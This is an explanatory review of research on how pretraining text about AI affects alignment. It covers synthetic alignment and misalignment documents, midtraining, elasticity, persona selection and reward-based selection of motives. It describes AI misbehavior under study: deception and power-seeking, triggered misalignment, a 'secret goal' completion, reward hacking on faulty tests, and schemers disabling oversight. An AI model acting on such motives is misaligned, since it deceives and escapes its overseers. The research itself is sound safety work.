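The figures before post-training measure part of the pretraining prior, the distribution of behaviors a pretrained model would produce in a given context. Adding alignment text changed this prior greatly on both the article and textbook questions. Adding misalignment text had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions.

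Every question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would score 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% is therefore closer to indifference than to a settled expectation that AIs misbehave. This model also had the strongest tendency of the four to choose by position, which pushes a score toward 50%, so some of the gap between it and the filtered model could come from position bias. That bias can't explain the scores of 9% and 6%, because they are far from 50%.

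### The same post-training for all four

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and the same direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 36 points more often than the model with added alignment text. Afterwards, the gap was 24 points with the system prompt and 22 without it, so roughly two-thirds of it remained. By the standard of the swap test, the pretraining text is a large source of these models' answers.

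The model with added misalignment text started out worst but ended up better than the unfiltered model after post-training, at 21% against 34% with the system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of undesirable behavior early in training makes that behavior easier to target in post-training. Earlier research on toxic text supports this idea. A model may be harder to train out of toxicity if it has never represented toxicity clearly.

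*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes two earlier methods that also keep bad text in pretraining but mark it as bad. Korbak and colleagues (2023) conditioned pretraining on human preferences, so that the model learns from undesirable text without treating it as the default. Maini and colleagues (2025) filtered some web text and rewrote unsafe documents as safer narratives. They also added examples of refusal and moral education, and tagged harmful content with a special token that helps steer what the model generates.

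The results give this explanation some support. With the system prompt, post-training lowered the unfiltered model's misalignment rate by 11 points and the misalignment model's by 30, although they had started only 6 points apart. But there was only one training run per condition, and the misalignment model's rate had already fallen sharply at the start of midtraining, even though the proportion of misalignment documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their set-up to explain the drop. Repeating the run with other random seeds would show whether it was due to chance.

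### Text added at the end of pretraining

The awkward result also disappears when the synthetic text is added only late in training. Tice and colleagues trained more models on the unfiltered text, adding about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents either during midtraining, which is roughly the last 9% of training, or in a short extra stage after midtraining. The models in the main comparison had received about 5.5 billion such tokens, spread throughout training. All the figures below are for article questions.

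| Synthetic text | When added | Before post-training (%) | After, no system prompt (%) | After, with the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45 | 35 | 34 |
| Alignment | Throughout | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Alignment | Midtraining only | 6 | 24 | 14 |
| Alignment | Extra stage at the end | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| Misalignment | Throughout | 51 | 27 | 21 |
| Misalignment | Midtraining only | 67 | 45 | 42 |
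| Misalignment | Extra stage at the end | 74 | 46 | 43 |

Before post-training, text added late in training had more effect than text spread throughout training, even though it used less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Most of the benefit of alignment text also survived post-training, though how much depended on the prompt. Text added only in midtraining gave about four-fifths of the full benefit with the system prompt and half without it. The extra stage at the end gave nearly all of the benefit with or without the prompt. Tice's group has since moved away from full pretraining runs because, according to *Announcing Geodesic Research*, midtraining "can do the job".

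Models that saw misalignment text late in pretraining were still worse after post-training than the model trained on unfiltered data. Exposure to bad examples therefore doesn't help by itself, and its timing seems to matter. Conduct learned in pretraining also doesn't have to be absorbed over hundreds of billions of tokens, since a developer can instill it in the last 1% of training. The stories about AI scattered through ordinary web text may matter less than what the model sees just before post-training.

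### What the two-choice questions leave out

These questions measure which option a model picks when both are spelled out, and a model that picks well could still act badly during a long task. Tice and colleagues used them because models of this size can't carry out such tasks. Their results are evidence of a rather specific inherited disposition. Fiction about virtuous AIs, mostly in low-stakes settings, worked much less well than the synthetic documents. The alignment documents also made little difference to the models' scores on the Big Five personality traits. The models seem to have learned how an AI behaves in the dilemmas that AI safety researchers write about, and the textbook questions pose similar dilemmas.

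The post-training was also poorly suited to overriding what the model learned in pretraining. Its safety data mostly concerned toxic content and requests for dangerous help, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking. It included no reinforcement learning, on agent tasks or otherwise. OLMo-2 7B, a similarly sized model from another developer, chose the misaligned option 8% of the time with the same system prompt, slightly less often than the model with added alignment text. The comparison is rough because OLMo-2's pretraining also differed, but it suggests that a low misalignment rate doesn't require special documents about AI.

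Post-training that targets conduct can also have broad effects. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that training models on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits improved their behavior on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training did not cover. The 24 points that survived in Tice's models may therefore reflect the post-training as much as the pretraining.

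### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested Tice's documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of the alignment documents, another on the same amount of the misalignment documents, and a third on neither. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. They had no safety training, because it might have hidden the effect of the documents.

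On Tice's questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but all were much better aligned than Tice's models, and the gaps between them were smaller. On seven evaluations closer to ordinary chat, the two sets of documents produced no consistent difference. With either set, the model was at least as well aligned as the untouched copy, which suggests that training on documents about alignment may have mattered more than whether the fictional AIs in them behaved well. In agentic tests, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

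This is evidence against the idea that the effects of stories about good AIs will carry over to agents. But OpenAI tried only one kind of document at one late stage, so the result doesn't rule out such an influence from pretraining.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tests more cleanly what happens when post-training doesn't determine a model's motivation. Its models assign trading ships to routes. Before learning the task, a model trains on documents describing dispatchers who either follow a charter of rules or maximize profit. It is then fine-tuned on 8,192 example assignments in which both motivations lead to the same choice. The documents play the same role as the pretrained weight w₂ in the toy cat-and-dog classifier.

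The first results matched what we would expect from the toy classifier. After training on 190 million tokens of charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) followed the charter 90% of the time on new assignments where the motivations conflict. After training on profit documents instead, it chose profit 92% of the time. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favored profit, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as the model that kept following it.

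That last finding is a reason not to read too much into two-choice questions about what an AI should do. The 164 examples also show how weak the influence of earlier training can be. It decided the outcome when fine-tuning provided no evidence, but a little evidence from fine-tuning was enough to override it. Earlier training didn't always have a large effect even on behavior that fine-tuning left out. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, the charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model.

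Midtraining can also teach a more complicated pattern at this scale. Edward James Young reports that he and his colleagues midtrained Nemotron 120B on documents describing AIs that are misaligned in a special mode, marked by a new token, and aligned otherwise. They found that this training could make misalignment generalize selectively.

### Do models spring back toward pretraining?

In all these experiments, pretraining leaves traces that post-training does not remove. A stronger claim is that pretrained behavior returns after post-training has removed it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this elasticity and divides it into resistance (a pretrained model tends to keep its original output distribution) and rebound (a more thoroughly post-trained model returns to that distribution faster when it is later trained in the opposite direction).

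To test resistance, they fine-tuned three Llama models on question-and-answer data and saved three checkpoints along the way. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones, and later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones. Training a later checkpoint back toward the pretrained model gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes substantial (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721).

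The loss on a text depends on how predictable the text is as well as on how far the model is from producing it, and the two directions use different texts. A lower loss therefore does not necessarily mean that the model changes more easily in that direction. If the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable responses, the backward loss would be lower even without any resistance. The later checkpoint had also received more training, which could itself lower the loss.

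To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started out better, declined faster, and ended up worse. In all cases the decline was steep at first and then leveled off. They interpret this as a quick return to the pretrained distribution followed by resistance to leaving it. The initial decline was steeper in larger models and in checkpoints with more pretraining.

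Ordinary gradient descent would produce a steeper fall, because a model that is very confident in safe answers makes larger errors on unsafe ones and so gets larger corrections. That doesn't explain the most interesting part of the result, which is that the better-trained models ended up worse. Longer pretraining could instead have this effect because it makes the weights more sensitive, as Springer and colleagues described.

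Ji and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect elasticity. They treat a language model as a program for compressing its training data, which is legitimate because predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. They then ask what happens to the compression of a large dataset D₁ (pretraining) and a much smaller one D₂ (alignment) when a little new data is added. Under assumptions about how the data are distributed, the damage to each is inversely proportional to its size. In their comparison with springs in series, the product

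|Dᵢ| · ΔKL(model‖Dᵢ)

is the same for both datasets, where ΔKL is the change in the KL divergence between the model's distribution and that of Dᵢ. If pretraining used a thousand times more data than alignment, new training would move the model a thousand times further from the alignment data than from the pretraining data.

The argument ignores the order of the training data, because it treats the model as having trained on all of it together. In practice, order matters a great deal. Tice's 500 million late tokens changed the pretrained model more than 5.5 billion spread throughout, and Baines's 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. The size of the pretraining corpus therefore can't alone determine which behavior the model shows.

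### A pull toward pretraining, or shallow recent training?

If safety training is easy to undo, it may be because that training is shallow. Almost any further training could then damage it, without pulling the model in a particular direction. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects evidence that safety training is shallow. As few as ten harmful examples can be enough to make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, so further training that changes how responses begin could disable a refusal without restoring anything from pretraining. But behavior added after pretraining isn't always fragile. Researchers have trained hidden behaviors into models and found that they persisted through several kinds of safety training.

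Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, come closer to measuring a pull toward the pretrained model. They fine-tuned safety-trained assistants on 3,000 harmless examples, selecting those with either the largest or moderate gradients. Llama-3.1-8B ended up closer to its pretrained version after training on the large-gradient examples than on the moderate ones (a KL divergence of 0.51 against 0.68), and further from its safety-trained version (0.14 against 0.06). Attacks on it also succeeded more often (15% of the time against 5%). A Qwen model changed in the same directions.

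So harmless training can move a model toward its pretrained distribution, which shallowness alone would not predict. However, the examples with large gradients mostly had very short answers, which are a poor match for an assistant's usual long responses. Training an assistant to give short answers may make it resemble a pretrained model in format, and the KL divergence would reflect that as well as any change in values. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these large gradients pointed back toward the pretrained weights. They did so slightly more than the moderate gradients in parts of the last layer, but not at all in the middle of the network.

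Models can also return toward their earlier post-training. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) caused emergent misalignment in safety-trained assistants by fine-tuning them on one narrow kind of bad answer. Training them on good answers of almost any single kind then brought misalignment close to zero, even on unrelated tasks. Askin and colleagues think the repair may have been so easy because the models had extensive safety training before the bad answers. This could be consistent with the data-volume argument, since the safety training used much more data than the narrow fine-tuning. But if the models were returning to anything, it was to earlier post-training, and a pull specifically toward pretraining would have made the repair harder.

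The best way to tell the explanations apart would be to take models with different pretraining priors, post-train them identically, and then train them further on unrelated data. If elasticity pulls models back toward pretraining, each would return to its own prior, whereas shallow post-training would wear off without separating them in that way. Tice and colleagues ran nearly this experiment, training their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programs. Pretraining had used over a hundred times as many tokens as supervised fine-tuning, so elasticity should have been easy to see. Instead, the models kept roughly the same misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training. However, post-training had already included similar questions and programs, so the extra training may have done little to disturb its effects.

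This evidence suggests that recent training is easy to reverse mostly because it is shallow. Bach's measurements don't rule out some pull toward pretraining, and it would be worth repeating Tice's test with less familiar data.

### Pretraining and the spread of later misalignment

Pretraining could affect how far bad behavior spreads once later training introduces it, even if pretrained conduct doesn't return by itself. Askin and colleagues tested this in an artificial setting where they controlled all the data. Each input is a sequence of symbols generated by one of ten domains, which stand in for topics. Each of twelve tasks has two valid answers, such as the last step of the sequence or the first. The researchers call one answer aligned and the other misaligned, although neither is better.

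Researchers pretrained small networks with different shares of the "misaligned" answer, then fine-tuned each to give the "aligned" answer everywhere. They then fine-tuned each network again to give the "misaligned" answer for a single task in a single domain, and measured how much more often it gave that answer in the other domains. On the easiest task, the increase was between 15% and 18% whether the "misaligned" answer made up 32.5% of the pretraining data or all of it. On the hardest task, the increase rose from about 7% to 15% over the same range.

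The networks trained on more "misaligned" data before fine-tuning showed the fine-tuned behavior more often in other domains. On the hardest task, its rate in other domains rose from 20% to 37% of its rate in the domain they were fine-tuned on. These figures imply that the rate in the fine-tuning domain was about 35% at one end of this range and 40% at the other, so nearly all the growth was in how much the behavior spread to other domains.

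Askin and colleagues suggest that a network performs a well-learned task with computations shared across domains, so a change made in one domain spreads to the others regardless of the pretraining mix. On a poorly learned task, its behavior may be more specific to each domain, and whether an answer spreads would then depend more on previous exposure to it. This is a conjecture about a small network whose answers have no moral content.

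Tice and colleagues found no comparable benefit in real language. They fine-tuned their four post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four, including the one with added alignment text, became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others.

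## Why might a language-model agent's goals come from pretraining?

Post-training rarely specifies what a language-model agent should aim for in unfamiliar situations, and the pretrained model already represents many characters with different aims. If post-training mainly selects one of these characters, the agent may pursue that character's aims wherever its training gave no guidance. There is good evidence that the characters exist before post-training and still affect behavior afterwards. The claim that the agent also inherits a character's goals has much less support, and relies partly on an analogy with image classifiers. Post-training can also reward some characters more than others, and the reward may then matter more than the pretraining.

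### The argument step by step

The full argument has five steps:

1. Post-training covers only a few of the situations that an agent meets in use.
2. In the situations it covers, many different goals would lead to the same rewarded behavior.
3. Post-training starts from a model that already represents many characters with aims.
4. Post-training changes this model fairly little, mostly by making some of the characters more likely and others less likely.
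5. In a new situation, the agent therefore pursues the aims of the character that post-training selected.

Hardly anyone disputes that post-training covers few of the situations an agent meets. An agent with access to a company's email and code will encounter combinations of requests, files and mistakes that no developer anticipated. Many goals can fit the rewarded behavior, which is partly a matter of logic, and the ship-routing experiment by Baines and colleagues provides a real example. Studies of pretrained models' internal activations directly support the claim that these models represent characters.

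The claim that small updates select among these characters is based partly on evidence and partly on analogy. Post-trained models seem to reuse most of the internal representations from pretraining. But the idea that fine-tuning doesn't change whatever its data don't cover comes from linear models and image classifiers, and may not hold for a modern assistant.

The conclusion about new situations depends most on the analogy with image classifiers. A fine-tuned classifier often falls back on what it learned in pretraining when it gets a sketch or an upside-down photograph, and an agent might fall back on a character in the same way. However, the classifier inherits only features, which have no aims. Direct evidence from language models is limited. On two-choice questions, Tice and colleagues' models kept much of the leaning they had after pretraining, but OpenAI found no significant difference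 on agentic tests.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text, because predicting what someone will say often requires modeling what that person believes and wants. In a story they use as an example, Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a network has to keep track of what each of them wants.

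Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the network writes in conversations with users. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. Each training example acts as evidence about this character, making the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have given that response. Post-training can still teach new abilities, such as a developer's own syntax for calling software tools, in which case the network simulates an Assistant who knows the syntax.

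Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers. Their own contribution is to name it, gather the evidence and ask how much of an assistant's behavior it explains.

### Evidence from generalization and behavior

The persona selection model offers an explanation of why training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment. A programmer who slips vulnerabilities into someone else's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more likely. Consistent with this explanation, the same code no longer made the model broadly misaligned when researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, since writing it on request is no sign of malice. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds later said that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the 19th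 century.

Descriptions of a character can have the same effect as demonstrations. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of this.

Such explanations are easy to find after the fact. One commenter on the post argued that the opposite result could have been explained just as well, since most people who write insecure code are careless and well-meaning. One author replied that the explanation only requires malice to be more common among people who write this code than among other programmers, and that many of the training examples were too blatant to look like ordinary carelessness. The result with bird names is harder to dismiss, but predictions made before the experiments would have been better evidence.

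Assistants also sometimes act like characters from their pretraining text in ways that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seems to get worse when it does.

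The closest example to an inherited goal comes from Claude Opus 4. Marks and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Paperclips are a stock aim of AIs in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that aim. So the network can complete a sentence about its goal with an aim from its pretraining text. But Marks and colleagues had already written that there was a secret goal, and the model's answer to the user was harmless. Writing about a goal once is also much weaker evidence of having it than steering toward it across varied situations would be.

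### Characters inside the network

Evidence from inside the networks is more direct. Researchers often use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Autoencoders trained on a pretrained model typically work well on its post-trained version too, which suggests that the two share most of their features. Some of these features represent kinds of character. Wang and colleagues (2025) found one in GPT-4o that became more active in emergently misaligned versions of the model and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening or weakening this feature made the misaligned behavior more or less common.

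*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions. Simple classifiers could detect emotional content in a pretrained model's activations as accurately as in those of its instruction-tuned version. The paper presents this as support for the persona selection model. The result supports the claim that pretraining supplies the features, but a model can represent anger without being disposed to act on it, let alone having a goal that anger would serve. Marks and colleagues also warn that reused representations may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would exaggerate how much models reuse pretrained representations.

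*The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the activations of three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters as they played 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most was how much a role resembles the Assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. The pretrained versions that the researchers examined had a very similar axis, which was already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches.

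The axis also affects behavior. Pushing activations away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities, and some invented human life stories for themselves. Pushing activations toward the Assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful responses to 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). According to Anthropic, a gentler method that only limited activations outside their normal range cut harmful responses by about half without lowering scores on ability tests.

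Models stayed at the Assistant end of the axis in simulated conversations about coding, but moved steadily away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the model's own nature. Anthropic describes the models as "only loosely tethered" to the Assistant. This is a problem for the argument about goals, because a character that changes during an emotional conversation can't give an agent an aim that persists across varied situations. The problem may be smaller for agents that mostly write code.

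### When the characters form

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the point at which these representations first appear. They used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining, and studied four personas: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. At each of 17 checkpoints, they had the model write text that expressed a persona and text that expressed its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two,

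v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.

They then added a multiple of v to the activations while the model wrote other text, and measured how much more strongly the text expressed the persona.

Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherent text. The vector for the evil persona reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints also worked on the fully post-trained model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final pretrained version. Unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine similarity near zero. The main results also held qualitatively for Apertus-8B, which was trained on different data.

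Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". In their models, supervised fine-tuning reduced only impoliteness. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened mainly during the next stage, direct preference optimization. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, made little further difference, but it used tasks with verifiable answers, which may have had little to do with these traits.

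Post-training appears to adjust some parts of a character much more than others. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much a model's answers change when it is given a persona with a particular attribute. Across pairs of models from before and after a training stage, the average size of these effects changed by a factor of between 0.76 and 4.96, though their direction generally stayed the same. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effects for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the differences between genders in all three tasks.

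Moskvoretskii and colleagues use "persona" to mean a behavioral disposition, such as rudeness. Steering a model with a vector shows that it can express a disposition, but not that it would do so on its own. These experiments are therefore good evidence that pretraining provides a range of characters, but weaker evidence about which aims an agent will have.

### How complete is the account?

Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a summary of the post by Marks and colleagues, expresses confidence that the account describes an important part of how current assistants behave. It expresses less confidence that the account is complete or that it will describe future systems well.

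Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on completeness. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like an alien creature, often drawn as a tentacled "shoggoth", that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. In an intermediate view, post-training adds a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, for example, the router could switch between characters until one held the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters wanted it.

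One experiment counts against the purest version of the operating-system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user assigns one task to heads and another to tails, then starts to report the result of a coin flip. In one version, heads meant a probability problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions, the post-trained model assigned a higher probability to the outcome with the more agreeable task, whereas its pretrained version typically assigned about 50% to each. Post-training therefore changed the network's predictions even when it is not writing the Assistant's lines. This could mean that the network has preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes.

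This account may become less useful as post-training grows. Networks that start from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, so a network can learn to pursue an aim without any characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues expect language models to reuse characters because this is a simpler way to fit today's post-training than building something new, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones for many purposes. But more post-training gives a model more opportunity to learn something new. Marks and colleagues did not find the account any less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they describe this as an intuitive judgment, not a measurement.

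### Whose goals are they?

A simulated character's goals may not be the network's goals, just as an actor who plays a murderer does not want to kill anyone. But if goals are defined by behavior, this distinction matters only if something outside the character can change what the system does. If the network plays the same character faithfully in every situation, the system steers toward whatever the character wants, regardless of whose goals they are.

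*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests one way the network and the character could differ. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 synthetic documents stating that Qwen3 believes some false claim. If the network only predicts what Qwen3 would say, it should repeat the claim when a system prompt tells it that it is Qwen3, and give the correct answer when the prompt tells it that it is Claude. If the network has the character's values, it should give the correct answer in both cases, because those values include honesty.

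When the error was harmless, such as a mistake about obscure biochemistry, the model usually repeated the false claim more often under its own name. This happened much less when the error could hurt the user, as with a false claim about when a toxic compound forms. The researchers conclude that the model behaves to some extent like a predictor but is mostly well described as just being Qwen3. They note that a prompt telling a model who it is may also work as an instruction to play the part. The experiment mainly concerns beliefs in one fairly small model, so it only slightly weakens the objection as it applies to goals.

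### Which character does training select?

Even if post-training only selects a character, the fine-tuning data might determine which one. In emergent misalignment, one of the main pieces of evidence for persona selection, fine-tuning on insecure code made a helpful Assistant sometimes malicious. Anyone who compared the two versions would attribute the change to the fine-tuning data.

Pretraining still has a role in such cases because it determines which traits go together. The developers of the insecure-code dataset chose one behavior, and the malice came from associations the model had learned in pretraining. The two stages can also depend on each other. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tracked a model trained from the start on text about a desirable AI persona. At the end of pretraining, it scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference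 that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Most of the gap between training methods appeared only after post-training. Pretraining apparently created a latent difference that post-training was needed to bring out, so the effect can't be neatly divided between the two stages.

This objection limits what the persona selection model implies. Under that model, goals would come mostly from pretraining only if the post-training data fit several characters about equally well, so that the pretrained network's biases determine which one emerges.

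### Aims that resemble no character

Longer training on agent tasks might produce aims that no character in the pretraining text has. A commenter on the post, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, argued for this view with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario he co-wrote. In the scenario, alignment training gives a model a helpful, harmless and honest identity, and agent training then distorts it. The model's concept of honesty shifts so that it interferes less with finishing tasks. Aims that were useful as means, such as gathering information and resources, gradually become ends in themselves.

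The commenter agreed when asked whether he meant that something descended from the Assistant would remain but would look less and less like any character in the pretraining text. The forelimb analogy applies here too, since a bat's wing and a whale's flipper share a set of bones but do very different jobs. Pretraining would then explain where the agent's mechanisms for pursuing goals came from, but not what the goals are.

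*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligent systems. No pretraining text comes from a real superintelligence, so a network trained to become one would have to extrapolate the Assistant's values to questions no human has faced. The essay also points out that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever search process finds rewarded answers, and that this process may have little to do with a character. A character can still affect which options the search produces and which one it picks. For example, if a baby is between a robot and the coffee machine, a kind Assistant controlling the robot would not think of kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it came up.

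A commenter on the essay argues that motivations strengthened throughout post-training would mostly persist as the model became more capable, and that the network would never suddenly have to predict an unfamiliar kind of being. That is plausible if a model's abilities grow while its values stay in use, but it doesn't address the gradual distortion described in *AI 2027*.

### A rival account: selection by reward

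Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, has proposed an account that starts from what training rewards. He calls it the behavioral selection model and explains its workings in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. It concerns "cognitive patterns", meaning patterns of processing in a network that choose its actions. Training keeps some patterns and removes others depending on what those actions earn. To predict which patterns will control an agent in use, Mallen asks which ones act during training in ways that cause training to keep them. He describes three kinds:

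- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence after training, for its own sake.
- Schemers want something else in the long run, and seek reward because getting through training will give them the power to pursue it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering the user or passing a particular set of tests.

At their best, all three behave identically during training. They could behave very differently afterwards. A schemer might try to disable human oversight, while a kludge would probably have no competent plan for doing anything so unfamiliar.

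Reward can't distinguish between patterns that behave identically in training, so something else has to decide between them, and the pretrained model's leanings are an obvious candidate. We can combine the two accounts by giving each motivation M a prior probability from pretraining and updating it on the rewarded behavior b in each training task:

P(M | training) ∝ P(M) × P(b₁ | M) × P(b₂ | M) × …

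The optimum under a KL penalty has the same form.

The coding agent from earlier earns a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. Suppose, with all numbers invented, that pretraining sets a prior probability of 90% that the agent wants the program to work, 9% that it wants the tests to pass, and 1% that it wants long-term power and passes tests as a means to it. On ordinary tasks, agents with any of the three motivations pass the tests equally often. On tasks with faulty tests, an agent with the first motivation passes 30% of the time, and an agent with either of the other two passes 90% of the time.

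| Motivation | Prior (%) | After 10,000 ordinary tasks (%) | After 2 more tasks with faulty tests (%) | After 5 such tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the program work | 90 | 90 | 50 | 4 |
| Make the tests pass | 9 | 9 | 45 | 87 |
| Gain long-term power | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The ordinary tasks don't distinguish between the motivations, so however many there are, they leave the prior odds unchanged. Each task with faulty tests triples the odds against wanting the program to work, so five of them outweigh a strong prior in its favor. Wanting the tests to pass remains nine times as likely as wanting power, because the two earn the same reward on every task. Pretraining can therefore determine some parts of an agent's motivation even when the reward determines other parts.

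A stronger prior delays this result but doesn't prevent it. If pretraining gave the two test-passing motivations a combined prior of one in a million, it would take 13 tasks with faulty tests to make them more likely than not. Similarly, a few revealing examples were enough to overturn the motivation that the ship-routing models had learned from documents.

Real training only loosely resembles this calculation. A motivation with a tiny prior might never come up in training, so it would never be rewarded. An agent may also act on a mixture of motivations instead of a single dominant one. The prior is also hard to measure. We can't determine how easily further training would turn a pretrained model into a schemer by counting how often it writes in the voice of one.

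The two accounts are therefore compatible in principle and differ mainly in emphasis. Persona selection emphasizes what the pretraining text makes likely, while Mallen's account emphasizes the tasks on which some motivations lead to more reward than others. Their predictions differ most for agents trained for a long time on tasks where a conscientious character would lose reward.

Mallen thinks an agent's own reflection may be the largest influence on its motivations, and his account leaves it out. He compares reflection to cultural evolution, which explains much of human motivation that natural selection does not. Current models tend to lose coherence in very long contexts, which limits how far reflection can change their motivations. Agents that have better memory, communicate with one another and have some control over their own learning could develop aims during use that no one would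 have predicted from their pretraining or rewards.

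## Does reinforcement learning on agent tasks replace what pretraining supplied?

Reinforcement learning on agent tasks seems to depend on abilities that pretraining supplied, which it can combine into long procedures that the pretrained model would almost never complete. Its effect on motives is less clear. When the scoring is flawed, this training can create new misconduct, and what the model already associates with that misconduct seems to affect how far it spreads. Most of the evidence concerns abilities, because it is much easier to check whether an agent solved a task than to determine why it acted as it did.

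### Success within k tries

Researchers often test for new abilities by giving a model many tries at each problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem on 5% of its tries has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k for a large k measures which problems it can solve at all.

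Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@64. In an invented example, a test has two problems, and a pretrained model solves each on 5% of tries. After reinforcement learning, it solves one on 80% of tries and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 40%, but its average pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final answer. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9% at k = 128.

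Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the starting model's correct answers to hard problems. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning. They also found that the starting model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they measured this on only two problems. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning comes from the starting model and cannot exceed it. Adding a KL penalty, which keeps a model's outputs close to the starting model's, did not preserve the range of problems the starting model could solve. Compared with training without the penalty, a small penalty gave a similar pass@1 and a much lower pass@128.

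### New abilities or rare ones?

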